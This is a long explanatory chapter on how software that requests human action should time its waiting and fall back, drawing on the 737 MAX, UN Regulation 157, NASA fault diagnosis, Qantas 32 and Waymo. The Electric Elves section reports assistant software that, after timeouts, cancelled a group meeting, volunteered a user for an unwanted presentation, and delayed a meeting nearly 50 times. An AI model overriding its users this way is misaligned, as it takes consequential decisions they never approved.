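One objection to simulator studies is that they make operators look faster than they are in service, because people in an experiment usually expect something to go wrong, while an operator on an ordinary night shift does not.

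After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a panel of experts from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), raised the same objection to the response times used in certification. FAA guidance for test flights has the pilot wait before responding to a planned malfunction, to imitate the time a pilot would need to recognize it and react. The wait allows at least 1 second for recognition and, depending on the phase of flight, 1 to 3 seconds for reaction. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) by GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, the panel found that companies seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds.

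The panel pointed out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. It found no studies to support the guidance, but it did find FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. According to The Peninsula, the panel also noted that automation can mask a failure and delay the moment when a pilot could notice it.

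The panel cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed even when they expected the event. The 4-second figure therefore seems too short for prepared pilots as well, and surprise adds to the problem.

The size of the effect strongly influences how many responses miss a time limit. In the invented example, if surprise doubles the median response time from 60 to 120 seconds and leaves *σ* at 0.6, the share of responses that miss a 120-second limit rises from 12 to 50 percent. With a 180-second limit, the share rises from 3 to 25 percent.

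For a sudden fault, it seems sensible to treat a simulator result as close to the best case, although simulators can also make people slower, for instance because the cockpit is unfamiliar or nothing is at stake. Experimenters can make the fault less expected by hiding the purpose of the study, as Au did with the 737 pilots, and by letting a long uneventful period pass first. They should also report responses to the first fault separately, because participants then expect another.

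### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the original design, a high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors could activate MCAS.

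The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again 5 seconds after they stopped using the switches. To stop MCAS for good, they had to carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes setting two cutout switches and then trimming the aircraft by hand.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the resulting movement, immediately counter the forces on the controls and follow the procedure they had memorized. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

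According to the international panel quoted in Bellamy (2019), MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second. In the 4 seconds that a pilot was supposed to need to respond, the stabilizer would move a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not get the other warnings that a failed sensor would have caused.

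On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column began to shake during takeoff, a warning that the aircraft is about to lose lift. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS pushed the nose down only after the crew had retracted the flaps. It did so for 10 seconds, two and a half times the assumed response time of 4 seconds. The pilots brought the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight, this happened more than 20 times in about 6 minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

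A different crew had just before flown the same aircraft with the same fault, and survived. They countered several movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then used the cutout switches. When he set them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the system out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the first MCAS trim movement lasted 9 seconds. The captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The flight recorder showed short electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer at cutout. MCAS activated again 5 seconds later,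 and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Both crews that crashed responded to the first stabilizer movement by countering what they could feel, as Boeing had assumed, but they did not immediately go on to the procedure that would have stopped MCAS. Measuring only the time until the pilots first moved the controls would have missed this. The Ethiopian crew's experience also shows why the time required has to include the time for an action to take effect. Setting the right switches prevented further stabilizer movements but did not undo the earlier ones.

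The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts together could affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including reassessing the 737 MAX and other airliners to account for every alert a fault could produce, developing methods to validate assumptions about pilots, and requiring diagnostic tools that show pilots which action matters most. Such a tool would need to compare the two sensors, since relying on the faulty one alone would repeat MCAS's error.

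### What has changed in the rules

A US law of 27 December 2020, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, requires aircraft manufacturers to show that they have used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must reflect what human factors experts generally accept. The law applies to new and modified designs for airliners with at least 30 seats, and to cargo versions of them.

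According to the text of the law that GAMA reprints, the requirement takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review, and the FAA decides which regulations are necessary. If it decided that none were, the requirement would apparently never take effect.

Another section of the law requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with different levels of experience in their operational evaluations. This should reduce the reliance on test pilots, though an airline pilot evaluating a new aircraft still expects something to happen. In 2023 GAMA also recommended that the industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic recognition and reaction times with representative pilots, allowing for surprise.

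FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the agency's rule, and the accompanying guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, is stricter about assuming pilots will respond correctly than the wording Boeing relied on. If a safety analysis depends on the crew, the manufacturer should verify that the aircraft gives the indication, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The manufacturer should also consult pilots and human factors specialists, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. If the crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and work out whether to change the task or the system.

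But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Once the manufacturer has shown that the crew will recognize the fault and that the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the required action. In the invented example, a response that came too late 3 percent of the time could pass this test and then be counted as never late. The same guidance asks that catastrophic equipment failures have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. When a design's safety depends on a pilot acting within a few minutes, the calculation may therefore give precise estimates for rare equipment failures but leave out a more likely failure, a late response by the pilot.

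## How long should the software wait, and what should it do if nobody responds?

Some responses will come too late or not at all, so software that asks for help needs a rule for when to stop waiting and a plan for what to do next. One of the more detailed studies of such rules took place in an office, where mistakes were embarrassing but not dangerous. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that ten people in their research group at the University of Southern California used in 2000.

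### The five-minute timeout

Each user had an assistant called Friday, which tracked the user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. Its hardest regular task was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer but did not always reply, and colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from users' earlier answers which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it asked and then waited indefinitely for an answer. When no answer came, colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time.

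The developers then added a timeout. If the user had not responded within five minutes, Friday made the decision. This worked better at first, but it led to some failures once the system ran around the clock. After timeouts, Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

After five minutes without a response, Friday had almost no new information about what its user wanted. The timeout limited the wait, but Friday then made the decision itself, although it was no better able to do so than before. It could have chosen something less drastic, such as delaying the meeting to give the user more time.

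Delays can also cause problems. One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

### A model of asking and waiting

Scerri and colleagues then worked out how to compare different plans for asking and waiting. Their model has four parts:

- **Decision quality** is the expected value of a decision made by a particular person or program. It allows for the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.
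- **Response probability** describes how likely a person is to respond at each moment after the request.
- **Waiting cost** is the total harm done by leaving the decision open until a given time.
- **An action that buys time**, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes, slows the growth of the waiting cost but has a price of its own.

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of handovers and actions that buy time. Scerri and colleagues write H for giving control to the human, A for the software (the "agent") acting alone, and D for buying time. The strategy H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then act if there is no response", which is what Friday did after the developers added the timeout. HDA means "ask, buy time, then act if there is still no response".

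To find the value of the strategy H(*T*)A, let *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> be the quality of the human's and the software's decisions, *W*(*t*) the waiting cost up to time *t*, and *p*(*t*) the probability density of a response at time *t*. If both qualities stay constant, the expected value is

*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W*(*T*)],

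where *S*(*T*) is the chance that nobody has responded by time *T*. The integral covers the cases in which the human responds in time, and the last term covers those in which the software takes over.

Buying time changes the waiting cost. If the software gains *v* seconds at time *d*, for a price *c*, the total cost by a later time *t* is

*W*(*d*) + [*W*(*t* − *v*) − *W*(*d* − *v*)] + *c*.

From time *d* onwards, the cost grows only as fast as it did *v* seconds earlier. One formula in the article's text reverses the signs of the two bracketed terms, but the table of equations has them right.

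### When to stop waiting

Suppose that the software has waited *T* seconds without a response and is considering waiting one moment longer. Let *h*(*T*) be the response rate, meaning the chance per second that the operator responds now, given that they have not responded yet. A response would improve the result by *Q*<sub>H</sub> − *Q*<sub>A</sub>. Meanwhile the waiting cost grows at the rate *W*′(*T*). The software should therefore keep waiting as long as

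*h*(*T*) × (*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *Q*<sub>A</sub>) > *W*′(*T*).

The formula for *V*(*T*) gives the same rule, because its derivative is

*V*′(*T*) = *S*(*T*) [*h*(*T*) (*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *Q*<sub>A</sub>) − *W*′(*T*)].

The rule includes only how much the loss will grow from now on, because nothing the software does next can change the loss from time already spent.

In this example with invented values, a decision by the operator is worth 10 and one by the software is worth 6. The operator takes 30 seconds on average to respond, and the chance of a response in the next second is about 1 in 30 however long the software has waited. Waiting t seconds causes a loss of 0.002*t*², which is 0.2 after 10 seconds but 7.2 after a minute.

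One more second of waiting brings an expected gain of 4/30, or about 0.133. After *t* seconds, the penalty for waiting grows by 0.004*t* per second, which reaches 0.133 at about 33 seconds. The table compares this limit with others.

| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.0 |
| Wait 10 seconds, then act | 7.0 |
| Wait 20 seconds, then act | 7.4 |
| Wait 33 seconds, then act | 7.6 |
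| Wait 60 seconds, then act | 7.3 |
| Wait 120 seconds, then act | 6.7 |
| Wait forever | 6.4 |

With the best limit, the software still acts alone about a third of the time. Any limit from 20 to 60 seconds comes within 0.3 of the best result, so the limit doesn't have to be exact. This helps because nobody is likely to know precisely how much harm waiting does in a real fault.

Under this rule, the software should wait less time for a slower operator, which may seem backwards. If the operator took 60 seconds on average instead of 30, the software should wait only 17 seconds, compared with 67 seconds if the average were 15. A slow operator is less likely to respond in any given second, so each second of waiting is worth less. This is true only when the software can take over. If only the operator can act, a slow response is a reason to ask earlier.

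Silence can also be evidence that no response is coming. Suppose one operator in five never responds and the others behave as before. After 22 seconds of silence, the chance that this operator will never respond has risen from 20 to 34 percent. The expected gain from waiting longer is then too small to justify the delay, so the best limit becomes 22 seconds.

If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the response rate is constant, neither side of the rule ever changes, so the software should either act at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion, which means that Friday's original design, which waited forever, would have been right for some tasks. A timeout helps when the harm grows faster as time passes or a response becomes less likely.

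The rule is based only on the next moment of waiting, which is a problem when nobody can respond yet. If an operator has to walk for four minutes to reach a valve, the response rate starts at zero, and the rule would make the software stop waiting immediately. For an action like this, engineers have to compare the full values of *V*(*T*) instead.

A separate, shorter timeout for acknowledgement also helps. An operator can press an "on my way" button within seconds, even if the action takes minutes. If nobody presses it, the software can look for someone else early, and if somebody does, it has good reason to wait longer for the valve.

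### How the office assistants improved

Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to respond to a message on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device, so a single time limit could hardly suit both. The table shows the expected value of four strategies for some of the cases they calculated. The user participates actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

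| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then act | Ask, delay the meeting, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

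The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. No missed meeting is that bad, so these numbers show little more than that the software should not wait forever. The other columns show that asking is very worthwhile when the user is in the office, but gains nothing for a large meeting when the user is away. Delaying that meeting makes things worse, because it inconveniences many people to gain time for a response that will probably not come.

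Scerri and colleagues found that giving the user more time to respond is most valuable when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high. The extra time is unnecessary if the user responds quickly and doesn't help if the user can't be reached.

In the earlier example with invented values, suppose the software reaches the 33-second limit and can slow the fault enough to gain 20 seconds. The extra time is worth about 0.65 at that point, so the software should slow the fault if doing so causes a smaller loss than that. It would then wait another 20 seconds before acting.

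The new version of Friday planned its steps with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. It worked out the best action for every situation it might encounter, so it could change its strategy when the user left the office. It could delay a meeting at most three times. Users could also forbid it from acting alone in certain situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting.

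The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the old one's serious mistakes, though it sometimes asked users a few minutes earlier than necessary.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The users included the developers, who had good reason to be patient, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software, preferring to arrive a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't treat them as late and delay the meeting.

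A simple timeout was good enough for another of the group's decisions, when to stop taking bids from people willing to give a presentation. The circumstances were much the same every time, and three lines of code that waited and then acted closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full planner did. The earlier timeout failed because Friday applied the same five minutes to decisions with very different risks.

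Scerri and colleagues also varied their planner's penalty for keeping people waiting and found that Friday asked for help most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was low, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it could decide alone. When it was high, Friday couldn't risk waiting for a user who might not respond. Software that follows this logic will ask for less help in the most urgent situations, even if its own judgement is poor. Engineers worried by this can improve the software's judgement or give it a less risky action to fall back on.

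### When only a person can act

All of these strategies work only if the software can do something useful when it stops waiting. The shuttle program could not close a valve, so if an astronaut had not responded, the leak would have continued even after a timeout.

In the model, the waiting cost stops growing as soon as the software acts. If the software merely gives up, the cost keeps growing. A timeout is therefore useful only if it leads to another action that might help, and there are five main possibilities:

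| Option | When it helps | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The operator missed the first request | The operator has left or cannot act |
| Ask someone else | Another person can reach the equipment in time | Everyone needs the same blocked route |
| Buy time | The software can slow the fault down | Slowing it causes serious harm of its own |
| Use a redundant path | The software can operate a second valve or pump | The same fault has disabled both |
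| Enter a safe state | The machine can stop without making things worse | The machine has to keep working, like an aircraft in flight |

Asking again is the easiest option, but each repeat helps less than the one before. Suppose operators miss 30 percent of first requests, 10 percent because they have left the room and 20 percent because they did not notice. If each repeat has the same chance of reaching someone in the room, a second request reduces the misses to about 14 percent and a third to 11 percent. Further repeats cannot bring the figure below 10 percent. It is better to change how the request is delivered, for instance by calling the operator's phone instead of showing the same message on the same screen.

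Asking someone else helps if the first operator is away, but both people may then respond. This does no harm if the second person tries to close a valve that the first has already closed. But if the request is to press a button that switches a pump on and off, the second person would undo the first person's action. The software should withdraw the first request before it makes the second, and show both people who now has the job.

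A late response can cause the same trouble when the software has already switched to a redundant path. For example, the software might ask an operator to open valve A, get no response, and open valve B itself. If the operator then opens valve A, the flow may be twice what the system needs. The software should remove the request from the operator's screen as soon as it no longer applies, and should keep monitoring valve A.

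A safe state is usually the last resort, since it means giving up what the machine was doing. The stopping rule can still help decide when to enter it, and the limit it gives is longer when the fallback is worse. In the example with invented values, suppose the software cannot repair the fault but can shut the machine down, which is worth 3 instead of 6. The operator's action is now worth 7 more than the software's, so the best limit rises from 33 to 58 seconds.

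If there is a hard deadline, the fallback also has to start early enough to finish:

latest start = deadline − time the fallback needs

The leaking tank from earlier empties in 12 minutes. If the software needs 2 minutes to shut the system down safely, it can wait at most 10 minutes. A second operator who needs the same 8 minutes 30 seconds as the first would have to receive the request within the first 1 minute 30 seconds. By the time the software could tell that the first operator had failed to close the valve, it would be far too late to send the second. This is another reason to ask for an early acknowledgement.

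### The automated car that gets no response

Rules for automated cars show how these choices fit together when the machine has a fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. According to the United Nations, the original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

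When the system cannot continue, it makes a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The reason may be a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, or a failure. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or other entertainment on the car's own displays stops. The system keeps driving.
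2. Within 4 seconds, the warning has to become stronger. Unless the car is standing still, it must now include something the driver can feel.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
4. After the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again until someone drives it.

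If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre can start immediately, because the system may soon lose its ability to steer or brake. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve without asking the driver first.

The 10 seconds is a minimum, and the regulation sets no general maximum. For planned events, it requires the demand to come early enough that the car would stop before the event even if the driver never responded, as in the formula above. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs at least another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. If the car did not slow down while waiting for the driver, the system would therefore have to issue the demand at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres before the event.

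Ten seconds is not long for someone who has been watching a film, since pilots in simulators needed 8 to 11 seconds to respond to urgent alerts. But the timeout can be short because the fallback starts gently and the driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. The braking may also get the driver's attention. Friday's five-minute timeout was much longer, but it ended with a cancelled meeting.

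The car may still be in danger after it stops. The system has to choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the lane the car is already in. A car stopped in a motorway lane is safe only as long as other drivers notice it. This may be why the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

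The regulation also requires more than a hand on the steering wheel to complete the handover. The system must detect that the driver holding the wheel is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. The driver can instead take control directly, such as by steering firmly enough while holding the wheel. These checks should prevent the system from handing the car to someone who has grabbed the wheel while half asleep.

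The system checks whether the driver could respond even when there is no problem. It monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. The driver counts as available only if at least two kinds of evidence have each confirmed it in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the system gives a warning. If the driver does not react, it makes a transition demand within 15 seconds.

If a driver faints at 130 km/h, the car could take about 64 seconds to stop after the last signs that the driver was available. This assumes that the system takes the full 30 seconds to notice, warns the driver for the full 15 seconds, begins the manoeuvre 10 seconds later and brakes at the normal limit. A system that checked whether the driver was available only when it needed help would not start this sequence until then.

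Friday similarly used a person's location to estimate how soon they would respond. Control rooms could apply the same idea by having operators confirm from time to time that they are at their posts, but overly frequent checks would distract them, and they might answer without thinking.

All these figures are requirements a car must meet to be approved. They do not measure how often drivers respond in time, or how often another vehicle hits a car that has stopped.

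### Are the waiting times changing?

The limits of 4 and 10 seconds still appear to be in place. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarizes a later amendment on lane changes and terms for starting the engine. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), two further proposals from 2026 concern how approval authorities share information and how manufacturers keep their safety management systems in line with the rules. None of these summaries mentions a change to the waiting times.

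UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved a broader set of rules in June 2026, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to one of the two draft regulations, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. An official told AFP that the rules should take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

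The new rules also cover systems that rely on a person to take over. If that person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. China's new national standard, which applies to new types of car from July 2027, requires much the same of cars that can ask a person to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car should aim to stop at the roadside, or within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, and the person must still be able to intervene.

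The UN's new rules may not set a fixed waiting time like the 10 seconds in Regulation 157. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a session report saying that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, its argument and evidence that the system is safe. Manufacturers would then apparently have to choose and justify their own waiting time.

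A limit that changes with the situation has an advantage, because the best limit depends on how quickly the driver is likely to respond and how fast the danger is growing. A car could wait longer on an empty road than in heavy traffic. But a changing limit works well only if the manufacturer's estimates of the driver and the road are accurate, and it is harder to check than a 10-second minimum, which an inspector can time with a stopwatch.

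## What happens when many requests arrive at once?

The waiting rules in the previous section assume that the software makes one request and that the operator is free to respond, but many faults lead to several requests at once. When a power unit fails, every pump, fan and sensor it supplies also stops, and each can set off an alarm and require its own procedure.

### One fault, many alarms

*Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work*, by McCann, Spirkovska and Smith, describes how alarms multiply on a spacecraft. If a failure that sets off the caution and warning system spreads to other equipment, that equipment sets off its own alarms. The crew then hear one alarm after another and see abnormal readings on several displays and a long list of fault messages. NASA engineers call the original failure the "parent" and refer to the equipment it has disabled or disturbed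 as the "children".

Someone then has to work out which message belongs to the parent. On the shuttle, the checklists had the same titles as the fault messages, so a crew that picked a child's message would also open the wrong checklist. *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier simulator test with crews from NASA's astronaut office. In the busiest scenarios, where several unrelated faults came close together, the crews failed to recognize 30 percent of the faults, compared with 10 percent when they used redesigned displays.

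Operators sometimes need to deal with the effects of a parent malfunction before the malfunction itself. In an example from McCann and colleagues, a failed electrical switch opens a valve, fuel flows into a thruster, and the thruster fires while the spacecraft is docking. The best immediate response may be to manually close the valves between the fuel tanks and the thruster, and deal with the switch later.

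### Tracing the alarms to one fault

NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) looks for the parent using a model of which components depend on which. McCann and colleagues illustrate the method with a pump that gets its power through a controller. Separate sensors measure the current to the pump, the pump's speed, and the flow beyond it.

| Current | Pump speed | Flow | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
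| Low | Low | Low | The power controller has failed |
| Normal | Low | Low | The pump has failed |
| Normal | Low | Normal | The speed sensor has failed |

In the first row, three separate sensor failures would also explain the readings, but a single failed controller is a simpler explanation.

Sometimes several faults fit the readings equally well. In a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, the failure of a 24-volt power converter looked the same as the failure of a 28-volt one. ACAWS lists both as possible causes and recommends a test. An operator points a camera at an outside spotlight that only the 28-volt converter powers, tries to turn it on and reports whether it lights up. This one request can settle the diagnosis. Meanwhile, the display marks the equipment that has stopped working whichever converter failed, so the crew can start planning around the loss.

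*Advanced Caution and Warning System, Final Report* (Spirkovska, Aaseng and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2011 test of ACAWS on a habitat in the Arizona desert. The team disabled components and compared two methods of diagnosis. The cautious method made no assumption about how many parts had failed. The other looked for the smallest number of failures that would explain the readings.

| Component the team disabled | Cautious method | Fewest-failures method |
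|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor unit | 9 suspects, none confirmed | The right component only |
| 24-volt supply, first run | 2 "failed" components and 89 suspects | The right component, one sensor and 9 other possibilities |
| 24-volt supply, second run | The right component and 91 suspects | The right component only |
| Control card | 87 suspects, none confirmed | 87 suspects, none confirmed |
| Input/output box | 10 "failed" components and 79 suspects | The right component and two sensors |

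The second method gave operators much less to sort through. It could not identify the control card. An additional manual test would have identified it, but nobody performed that test.

Timing was a bigger problem than the team had expected. In complex failures, up to 80 seconds passed between the first abnormal reading and the last, and the diagnosis could change during that time. Software that makes a request after the first few readings may ask for the wrong action, but waiting for all of them can use up more than a minute of the time available.

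In *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues describe two more tests of ACAWS that NASA ran on the habitat in 2012. In the later test, four people lived in the habitat for ten days and dealt with failed power ports manually, by consent or with full automation. Comments from the earlier test were favourable. One flight controller said "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". This saved work, but a controller who had stopped checking the diagnosis might have said the same thing.

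### Does finding the parent help the operator?

Hayashi and colleagues tested this directly with a different diagnostic program. They trained eight pilots for about twelve hours each, then had them handle electrical faults during simulated launches while also watching for colour changes on a flight display. Each pilot flew seven launches with shuttle-style alarms on modern displays, and seven in which software also named the likely parent fault and let the pilot open its checklist with one selection.

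A trial counted as failed if the pilot did not use all the right checklists or left the switches in the wrong positions. In the trials with two faults, the second came 55 to 90 seconds after the first.

| Result | Without a diagnosis | With a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Failed trials with one fault | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Failed trials with two faults | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Colour changes missed while working on a fault | 30 | 3 |

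All of the improvement in accuracy came from the trials with two faults, when the pilots had the most to do. The diagnosis saved about 19 seconds on average. Opening the right checklist automatically saved another 20 and needed far less new software.

The two systems also had different graphics and switch controls, so the diagnosis may not account for all of the improvement. The better system had a small drawback, because its main alarm did not sound until the program finished its diagnosis, which usually took 5 to 7 seconds.

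In two of the scenarios, the researchers made the program name a parent fault that did not exist. Pilots failed only one of these eight trials, fewer than the earlier evidence on automation bias might lead us to expect. Without a diagnosis, they failed four of eight trials of the same scenarios. This is possibly because the checklists in the better system often began with a check, such as whether a voltage was really low. Eight trials are too few to show that such a check is enough.

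### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board took off from Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes later, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traces the failure to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin.

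The A380's monitoring system, ECAM, shows pilots what has failed and which steps to take. It first warned that the engine was overheating, then displayed what ATSB calls a "multitude" of other messages. Australian Aviation cites reports of more than 50 warnings. The captain flew the aircraft and told the first officer to start the procedures.

The crew first decided how much time they had. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes and flew in a holding pattern near the airport. They kept reviewing that decision. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes, and the aircraft landed about an hour and three quarters after the engine failed. No one on board was injured.

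The crew did not carry out every step that ECAM presented. Before following a procedure for a badly damaged system, they studied that system's display to understand what was wrong. The fuel system took particularly long. They had begun a fuel transfer as part of the engine failure procedure, but they started no more because they could not be sure the system was intact. Moving fuel between tanks normally corrects an imbalance, but in a damaged wing it could send fuel into a leaking tank. One of the pilots looked at the wing from the cabin and saw fuel streaming from it.

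Some messages added work but no new information. When the crew reset the fuel management computer, ECAM brought back fuel procedures they had already completed. A low-oil warning for the failed engine also kept returning. The crew tried to discharge each of that engine's two fire extinguisher bottles twice because they never got confirmation that either had worked. Investigators later found that one had discharged, but the damaged wiring had prevented the cockpit from showing it.

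The pilots also missed an emergency call from the cabin crew, who had seen the damage. The call lights a lamp and sounds a horn in the cockpit, but the pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. The ATSB found that this did not make the flight unsafe but delayed potentially important information.

Even the landing calculation went wrong because of the number of failures. The pilots entered nine failed systems into the landing software, along with the aircraft's maximum landing weight. The software adds a safety margin for differences in pilots' landing technique. It added this margin once for each failure instead of once for the landing, and so calculated that the runway was too short. The aircraft was actually heavier than the maximum, and above that weight the software added the margin only once. When the pilots entered the actual weight, the software calculated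 that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

This flight is a good example of a crew using judgement when many requests arrive at once, but the crew was unusually large. Five pilots were in the cockpit because of a training exercise, so three could inspect the damage and calculate the landing distance while the captain and first officer worked. A crew of two would have had to do all of this themselves or leave some of it undone.

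### The San Francisco power cut

Many machines can also overload the same operators by sending requests at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis froze during rides, and that videos showed several stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing.

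Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before they go. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a human does this check. Waymo's remote staff supply information but take no physical action, because the car still does the driving. Otherwise, the car waits much as software waits for an astronaut to move a switch.

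Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Their requests came in a spike and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests it received or how long the delays lasted. If, for example, one crossing in ten had led to a request that took a minute to answer, the staff would have had almost 12 hours of work, much of it arriving at the same time.

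Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Stopping may be an acceptable safe state for one car, but many cars stopping on the same evening can block a city's streets and delay its emergency vehicles. A company therefore has to judge its fallback by what happens when the whole fleet uses it.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. After this outage, it promised to improve its emergency procedures and to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In an update on 5 January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was rolling out the new software across its fleet.

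The update should help because one message about the power cut can replace many separate requests. But it also creates a new risk, because mistaken outage information could make cars across the city less cautious at the same time.

### Why the queue grows so quickly

A simple model shows how a backlog can form even without a power cut. Suppose one operator answers requests in the order they arrive. Requests come at random, at an average rate of *λ* a minute. Handling times vary randomly around an average of one minute, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The average time from making a request to completing it, in minutes, is then

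*W* = 1 / (1 − *λ*).

| Requests per minute | Time the operator is busy | Average time to completion | Requests that take over 10 minutes |
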